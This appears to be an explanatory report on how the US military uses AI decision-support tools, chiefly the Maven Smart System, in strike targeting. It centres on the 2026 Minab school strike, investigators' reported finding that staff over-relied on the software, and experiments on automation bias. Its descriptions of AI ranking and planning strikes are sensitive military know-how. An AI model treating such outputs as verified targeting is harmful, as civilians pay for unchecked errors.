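# AI decision support in US military targeting: the Minab school strike, overreliance and accountability

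## How does the US military choose and check a target with AI?

An AI decision support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends information for a human decision but does not fire weapons itself. The US military's flagship system is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a platform from the data company Palantir on which staffs combine intelligence and plan strikes. Maven became widely known during the US and Israeli war on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, US missiles struck a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, that investigators counted overreliance on an AI-enabled targeting platform among the causes. Assessing that finding requires knowing how a building gets onto a strike list and who is supposed to notice if it should not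 be there.

### A deliberate target, step by step

US doctrine divides targets into deliberate ones, which staffs select and review in advance, and dynamic ones, which turn up or become urgent during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle for both: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The phases overlap, and details have probably changed since 2018, but the order is clear enough to follow one building through it.

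The process starts with the building's entry in a database. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon has since replaced, the authoritative source for these entries was the Modernized Integrated Database. Each facility in it had an identification number, coordinates and a five-digit code for its function, and codes beginning with 496 meant civilian schools. Staffs drew up the first version of the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools and hospitals, by querying the database for protected codes. That query would have missed a school listed under a military code.

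Three organisations helped maintain the no-strike lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, supervised the offices that produced records on protected facilities and kept its own data on places such as schools and religious sites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, supplied the images, outlines and measurements used to locate each site. A regional headquarters such as US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, owned the list for its area, which its commander approved and a single coordinator was meant to manage. Central Command also keeps the target lists and directs the strikes. The instruction also gave every commander, analyst and weapons operator an "inherent responsibility" to locate targets accurately and to identify protected sites nearby.

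Once an analyst nominates a facility as a possible target, staff open an electronic folder on it, called the target package. It contains the location, identity, imagery and weapon choice that a commander uses to approve a strike. The package must cite evidence, and Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of showing that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians.

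Two reviews can follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies judge whether the package describes the facility's function correctly. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional, although Popular Science describes it as a requirement for the agencies' approval. Commanders are to request it where they see a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, since vetting every target would overload the agencies. An error that nobody suspects may therefore never reach the people best placed to find it. In validation, a board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto the joint target list. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew public attention to a Pentagon manual, which warned that careless target development could, in extreme cases, do strategic damage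 to the United States and its allies.

Staff then compare the target list with the no-strike list. The 2015 instruction called for this whenever either list changed, and again before an attack, using the latest version. It also required a school inside a military base to have its own record and code, and staff had to assume that the school was protected unless they confirmed otherwise. The school and the base could share an identification number, and then only the function code, a suffix and often the name distinguished them. The comparison catches only sites that are on both lists, so it cannot catch a school that nobody entered as a school.

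Next come the weapon and the estimate of civilian harm. Specialists known as weaponeers match a munition to the target, and trained analysts work through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or angle of attack spare them?
4. How many civilians is the strike likely to kill or injure?
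5. Is that harm excessive for the military gain, or does a higher commander need to decide?

The 2015 revision reworded the opening question to reflect that identifying the target was not mainly the harm analyst's job. In the estimate, the analyst therefore deals mostly with what surrounds the target and relies on others to identify the target itself.

The instruction also required the imagery behind the estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change. A footnote added that this limit did not imply a schedule for updating the database. An analyst could therefore have a recent image of a target whose label was many years old.

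A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list, so one decision can cover many buildings. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. After approval, tasking orders go out and the units that will fire plan the strike in detail. For planned targets, this stage is supposed to confirm earlier decisions, but it can still change or cancel them. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

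The planning cycle for air strikes runs to 72 hours, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The paper traces this timeline to the Vietnam War and describes how its slowness frustrated the US commander in Iraq in 2003.

### What Maven does along the way

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to run image-recognition software over drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the current platform through a series of exercises. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences for it. In March 2026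 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The military has since extended it to logistics, readiness and budgeting data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Its most basic function is data fusion. In 2024, Central Command's version combined data from 179 sources on a single map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts.

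Fusion matters at the start of the process, when staff look for possible targets. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven cross-references open sources with classified ones, including the DIA's military databases. If a database entry is out of date, Maven can spread the error faster and to more people, and the entry can look current because it appears on the same screen as live data.

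At about the same point, object-detection models scan satellite or drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a potential target. Analysts are supposed to confirm or reject each label, and the interface lets them do so quickly.

For the later steps, Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also drafts courses of action, including the line of attack and the munitions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the speech and Stanley's remark that the work used to need eight or nine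 systems.

Less is known about AI in the protective steps. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among the tasks that AI-enabled tools on the platform perform or assist. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, summarising the Guardian, adds that the system takes weapon stockpiles and past performance into account and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, software is now involved in nearly every step between the database and the commander. Neither CSIS nor RUSI lists a function that checks whether an old record is still accurate. Much of the public detail comes from demonstrations and Palantir's own documents, which show what the platform can do. RUSI notes that it remains unclear how Central Command's staff used each function in Iran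 and how closely people supervised it.

### Computer vision and the language model

Maven uses two kinds of AI, which news coverage has often confused. Project Maven was built around computer vision models, which developers train on specialised data for a narrow job, such as finding vehicles in satellite images. Large language models learn from web pages, books and computer code, and they can answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and suggest plans. In Maven they run through a Palantir software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes tools there for asking questions about uploaded files and for building assistants. A former Maven technology chief at the NGA told the journalist Katrina Manson that a language model can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns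 over time.

The language model behind these functions has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Reports disagree about what Claude did in the Iran campaign. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints part of a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to target in real time and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) go further in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, saying that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by importance.

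Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules and models work together and does not itself recommend targets. By this account, Maven's fusion and damage-assessment functions are older than any language model. The reprinted Post passage credits the targeting work to Maven as a whole, so it does not show whether Claude itself recommended targets. Nobody has published what operators asked Claude or what they did with the answers.

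The Pentagon has also officially credited another model. In a sworn declaration, Stanley stated that the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the declaration named Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Stanley made the declaration to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data facilities, so the Pentagon had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok.

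Claude's place in Maven had become uncertain after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and telling its own vendors to remove Claude, though the military kept using the model in the Iran campaign while waiting for a replacement. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

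### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Requiring a person to approve an action before it happens is known as keeping a human in the loop. That approval can be a small part of the work. In the Army's version, once a person approves, Maven automatically sends the target data and firing orders to the artillery units.

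Such an arrangement can fail through automation bias or overreliance even with a human present. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. An analyst shows this bias by taking the absence of a warning beside a building as confirmation that the building is military. Overreliance is trusting a system to do something it can't do or wasn't built to do, such as treating a platform that merges records as if it had verified them. Klare uses "automation bias" for increased reliance on AI targeting in general, but the narrower meaning is more useful because a staff can rely heavily on a tool and still check its output.

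### Speed and scale

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported, and a White House accounting on 8 April gave a similar figure. The first day's total was roughly three times the average of about 340 targets a day.

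It is harder to tell how much of the tempo is due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Cooper described the operation as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. Both claims may be defensible on some baseline, but they differ widely, and CSIS does not explain how it reached its figure. The strike count is also weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a given target package, since staffs can prepare deliberate targets months or years ahead.

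The most quoted measure of efficiency compares performance in exercises with performance in combat. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, which crews must hit quickly, so the result does not directly apply to the slower review of deliberate targets. It also measures output per person, and Probasco gives no rate of misidentified targets for either cell. CSIS nonetheless concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its figures on speed and staffing do not support that claim.

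Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour on the battlefield, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

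## What happened at Minab, and what did the Pentagon's investigators find?

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the south-eastern city of Minab, stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It adds that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017 and that new walls cut off the medical clinic next door in 2022.

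Fences and doors separated the school from the base, but the two were very close together. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* still places the school inside the same walled compound as the base. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name, which serve families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others were local children from Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority. Under the 2015 no-strike instruction, a school inside a base is presumed to be protected, and that presumption would have covered this school.

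### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, during Ramadan. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and started phoning parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

Accounts differ on how much warning the families had. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths from open sources. One mother remembered a teacher calling at 11. A father who lived nearby collected his 10-year-old son straight away and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later, a Minab resident told the Associated Press.

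Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with the preschool class and survived with injuries, estimated that the first missile hit at about 11:16. The news site Etemad Online gave the time as 11:20. Zakeri said that the missile struck the school steps and that a second one hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that between the two strikes, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the principal rang parents to come for them. The second missile then hit that part of the building too, and only a few of the children there survived. All this would be hard to do in less than a minute, so either the gap was longer than Zakeri thought or the doctor's account merges several moments. The two-storey building collapsed almost completely.

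It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school. Most survivors quoted by Airwars describe two, and Airwars itself reports "at least two". A spokesman for Iran's education ministry and the Los Angeles Times both gave the number as three. The Associated Press could not verify a number, but its analysis of satellite images showed hits on at least five buildings in the compound, so some people who counted three may have included an explosion next door.

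The type of weapon is better established. The New York Times verified a video from Iran's Mehr News Agency that shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base beside the school that day. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

### Why the death tolls differ

| Who counted | Date | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | 28 February | 51 pupils |
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 pupils |
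| Iranian state media | early March | 168 people |
| Iranian officials, as cited by The New York Times | 11 March | at least 175 people, most of them children |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156 people, including 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 8 October | at least 157 people, including 123 children |

The early totals came before many of the bodies could be identified. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said about 40 percent were unidentifiable at first, and forensic staff had to rely on DNA tests for many of them. After the tests, the county prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, cut the official total from 168 to 156. His figure consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic and a six-month foetus. It includes a first-grader, Makan Nasiri, whose remains were not found through DNA testing.

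Airwars, by contrast, builds its minimum count from named individuals and looks for an independent source before including any name that comes from a government official. It had found such sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names before further research brought its minimum to 157, including 123 children, none older than 13. Its upper estimate is 168. Its count is therefore close to the prosecutor's, although the prosecutor's comes from a party to the war and Airwars is an outside group that had no access to the site.

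The figure of 168 has become a political symbol. Iran's footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup, and the country's negotiators in the talks on pausing the war called themselves "Minab 168". A CNN report carried by the local station KEYT cites Iranian state media as giving a count of 168 children and 14 adults, whereas earlier reports gave 168 as the total for children and adults together. American coverage has also used other high numbers, including "at least 175" in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and roughly 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

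The lower figures deserve more trust because Iran's own prosecutor reduced the count, even though the government had every reason to keep the higher number. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, although the place is commonly described as a girls' school. According to the prosecutor's breakdown, 73 of the dead pupils were boys.

### From an old label to a set of coordinates

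Reports of what the military's investigators had found appeared within two weeks. On 11 March The New York Times reported that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake, citing US officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings. Two officials also confirmed American responsibility to The Intercept. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited one official, who said that the preliminary assessment had led to a formal investigation. In that investigation, here called the Minab inquiry, investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike.

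All of these sources were anonymous, and the three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. But their account fits the satellite images and the video, which don't rely on any official's word. Of the reported findings, the best supported is that the US was responsible for the strike.

The error reportedly began with the building's entry in the DIA's files. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the agency's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military target when the DIA passed it to US Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. If this is right, the missiles hit the building that staff had selected, but staff were mistaken about what the building was. It also suggests why the no-strike list did not protect the school, since a search for protected codes would miss a building coded as military. A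 US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

In March investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA held anything newer. A Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times in July gave part of the answer. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the people who build target packages never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

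The database is the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these flaws, a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts and did not directly address the problems.

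The Associated Press has since reported the missed note, citing a US official who said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago and that the discovery was not shared widely enough between staffs and agencies. This makes the note one of the better-supported parts of the story, although both reports rely on people familiar with an unpublished inquiry and nobody has released the note itself. It also suggests that the failure lay in sharing intelligence rather than collecting it, since someone had noticed the school and written it down seven years before the attack.

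The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the school was easy to recognise. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg's September investigation describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. So the age of the images cannot be the whole explanation. Either they were older than reported, or whoever looked at them was not checking what the building was for.

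Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the second possibility easier to understand. Reviewers who started from the old information, and did not compare recent images with earlier ones, would have had little reason to doubt the label that marked the whole area as military. There was public information about a school on the site, but a reviewer would have had to look for it.

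When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose work the inquiry has also examined. Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what other agencies send them, though The New York Times adds that this checking sometimes does not happen in the opening days of a war. But there was time before this war to check a fixed building beside a known base. Central Command did review its targets before the campaign, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

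The US military had made a similar mistake before it had any such software. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

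### What staff expected of Maven

According to Bloomberg, some of the Minab planners trusted software to do the checking that the Belgrade planners had trusted another agency to do. Bloomberg's investigation of 19 September, which drew on officials involved in the Minab inquiry, reported that investigators had found four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Erfan's summary of the part about the Maven Smart System, staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and used Maven to compress hours of building and vetting target lists into minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the platform to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence in the file on Minab, but no flag appeared.

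This claim is more specific than "AI chose the school". People who wrongly believe a system will warn them of errors may stop checking for themselves, which can be worse than having no warning system. Treating the absence of a flag as evidence that the record was sound would be automation bias. It would also be overreliance if Maven had no function for checking old records.

Palantir told Bloomberg in its defence that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. This suggests that finding bad intelligence was not Maven's job. If so, the staff who relied on it to do that had misunderstood their own tool, which is close to what the investigators reportedly concluded. Palantir has since given Maven functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target and flagging inconsistencies.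 Its denial of responsibility therefore describes how the work was divided at the time of the strike, and is little evidence of what the software could have done.

The overreliance finding is less well supported than the findings about the database. It comes from a single news organisation, though its sources were directly involved in the inquiry. Erfan's summary comes from a partisan newsletter, but a separate French one, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also lists excessive use of Maven as a contributing factor, alongside faulty intelligence and old images. Neither summary shows that the people who handled the Minab target expected a warning, or that any of them skipped a check because they did, so that expectation is only a plausible cause of the strike.

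EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. Erfan's longer summary of the investigation does not include this claim. The available evidence supports only the claim that Maven failed to flag a school already on the target list, which is a different failure from proposing the school as a target.

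In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, and that the error was more likely an ordinary human one. The September finding is compatible with this because overreliance is itself a human error, though how much overreliance is to blame is disputed.

The inquiry may also have lacked depth on intelligence, because investigators reached conclusions about an intelligence failure without the review that would normally explain it. Their findings went to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers, KEYT reports. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the standard intelligence review, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites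 CNN. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the same review as delayed.

### What the United States has acknowledged

No named US official appears to have said publicly that American missiles hit the school, or that AI contributed to the strike. As of June, Airwars notes, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its own strikes on an IRGC base. This is the nearest thing to an official admission. It places American weapons near the school at the time but does not confirm that one of them hit it, and the military had not admitted causing any civilian harm.

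President Donald Trump has made conflicting statements about who was responsible. On 7 March he told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran". Two days later, when a reporter asked why nobody else in the administration was blaming Iran, he said he did not know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's results. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made" and "Nobody did that on purpose", according to Crust News, a site strongly opposed to the administration. Those remarks come close to an admission, but around the start of July he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press.

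The denial is hard to reconcile with what the military knew. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff understood within hours that the United States was responsible. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the military knew at once that it had carried out strikes in the area, but needed time to verify that a school had been hit.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has confirmed that an investigation exists and said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Admiral Cooper of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Nothing had been published by 13 July, when members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident was still under investigation.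 That month the State Department also dismissed a UN fact-finding mission's report as not credible. The report had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Officials' public statements about AI concern the campaign as a whole, not Minab specifically. According to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Cooper has confirmed that Central Command uses AI in various ways. Klare reports that senior officials have also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command but now holds no office, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

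The finding comes from officials speaking anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. The Pentagon itself has neither confirmed nor denied it, so headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" for the strike are wrong about the source. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before the midterm elections on 3 November. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report or confirmed any of its findings.

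## Why do people defer to a machine's recommendation?

Psychologists divide automation bias errors into two kinds. A commission error means following a wrong prompt, often without checking it and sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. If Maven had proposed the school at Minab as a target and an analyst had agreed, that would have been a commission error. Bloomberg's sources described something closer to an omission error, in which some staff expected a warning about old intelligence that did not appear.

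Omissions are harder to guard against than wrong recommendations, which at least give people a claim to dispute. A stale record looks just like a current one, and the lack of a warning can mean either that the software checked the record and found no problem or that it never checked.

Those two possibilities leave very different amounts of risk. Suppose that 1 percent of records are out of date. If the software flags nine in ten of those and raises no false alarms, an unflagged record has about a 0.1 percent chance of being out of date. If the software has no such function, the chance is still 1 percent, so an analyst who wrongly believes it does underestimates the risk tenfold. Experience is unlikely to correct that belief quickly, because 99 of every 100 unflagged records are current. An analyst who checked 50 of them would have about a 60 percent chance of finding none out of date.

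### Students and pilots in simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and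 gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Two other results make it harder to conclude that the students simply trusted the computer too much. The aided students relied on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. Deferring to the aid usually led to the right response, which is probably part of why people do it. But average accuracy is a poor measure for targeting, where one kind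 of mistake does far more harm than another.

Skitka's team offered several explanations, which Aviation Today summarises. People prefer the option that takes the least mental effort. They work less hard when they share a task, even with a machine, and feel less responsible for the result. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. The experiment gives some support to the explanation about responsibility, because students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). However, these figures come from only 39 students, who answered after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their own mistakes.

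Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then triggered a false fire message during a simulated flight. Almost all of them shut down the engine, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any investigation that depends on asking staff what they checked, including the Minab inquiry. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers tried to create that feeling by making some pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance.

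Skitka tested 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and found that having a partner reduced neither omission nor commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions didn't help either. Training that explained both errors lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no significant effect on omissions. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a reviewer with no other work, though few reviewers on a busy staff are in that position.

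### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

The experiments closest to military work ask people to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and the participant could keep or change their first answer after seeing it.

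Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes changes to the right answer, so it isn't an error rate. Taking advice was often sensible, because the average participant had correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their minds after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some users more deferential.

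Participants also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, they switched most often for the human analyst. When it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw.

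Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and AI background. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

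Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this encouraging result, though they say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets averaged 77 percent on the practice rounds, and the civilians averaged 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but people who are better at the task may differ in other ways too.

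The paper also measures the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. It puts the rate at about 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for civilians, but these figures are probably too high. The cadet analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 AI trials that the design would produce (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had also given would then count as having rejected its advice.

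Algorithm aversion can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down a passenger aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. A military that simply taught its staff to distrust software would risk more errors like this.

The cadet experiment did not test omissions, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of error reported at Minab.

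### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

In Skitka's simulator, the evidence that contradicted the aid was always on the same screen. In the Minab case, the note identifying the school was reportedly in a tool that was not connected to the target database, so a targeteer could have trusted the software less than any of Skitka's students did and still have missed the note.

Decision aids in laboratory studies also fail far more often than most working systems. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff who use a database that is nearly always right may therefore check it less than the students checked their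 aid.

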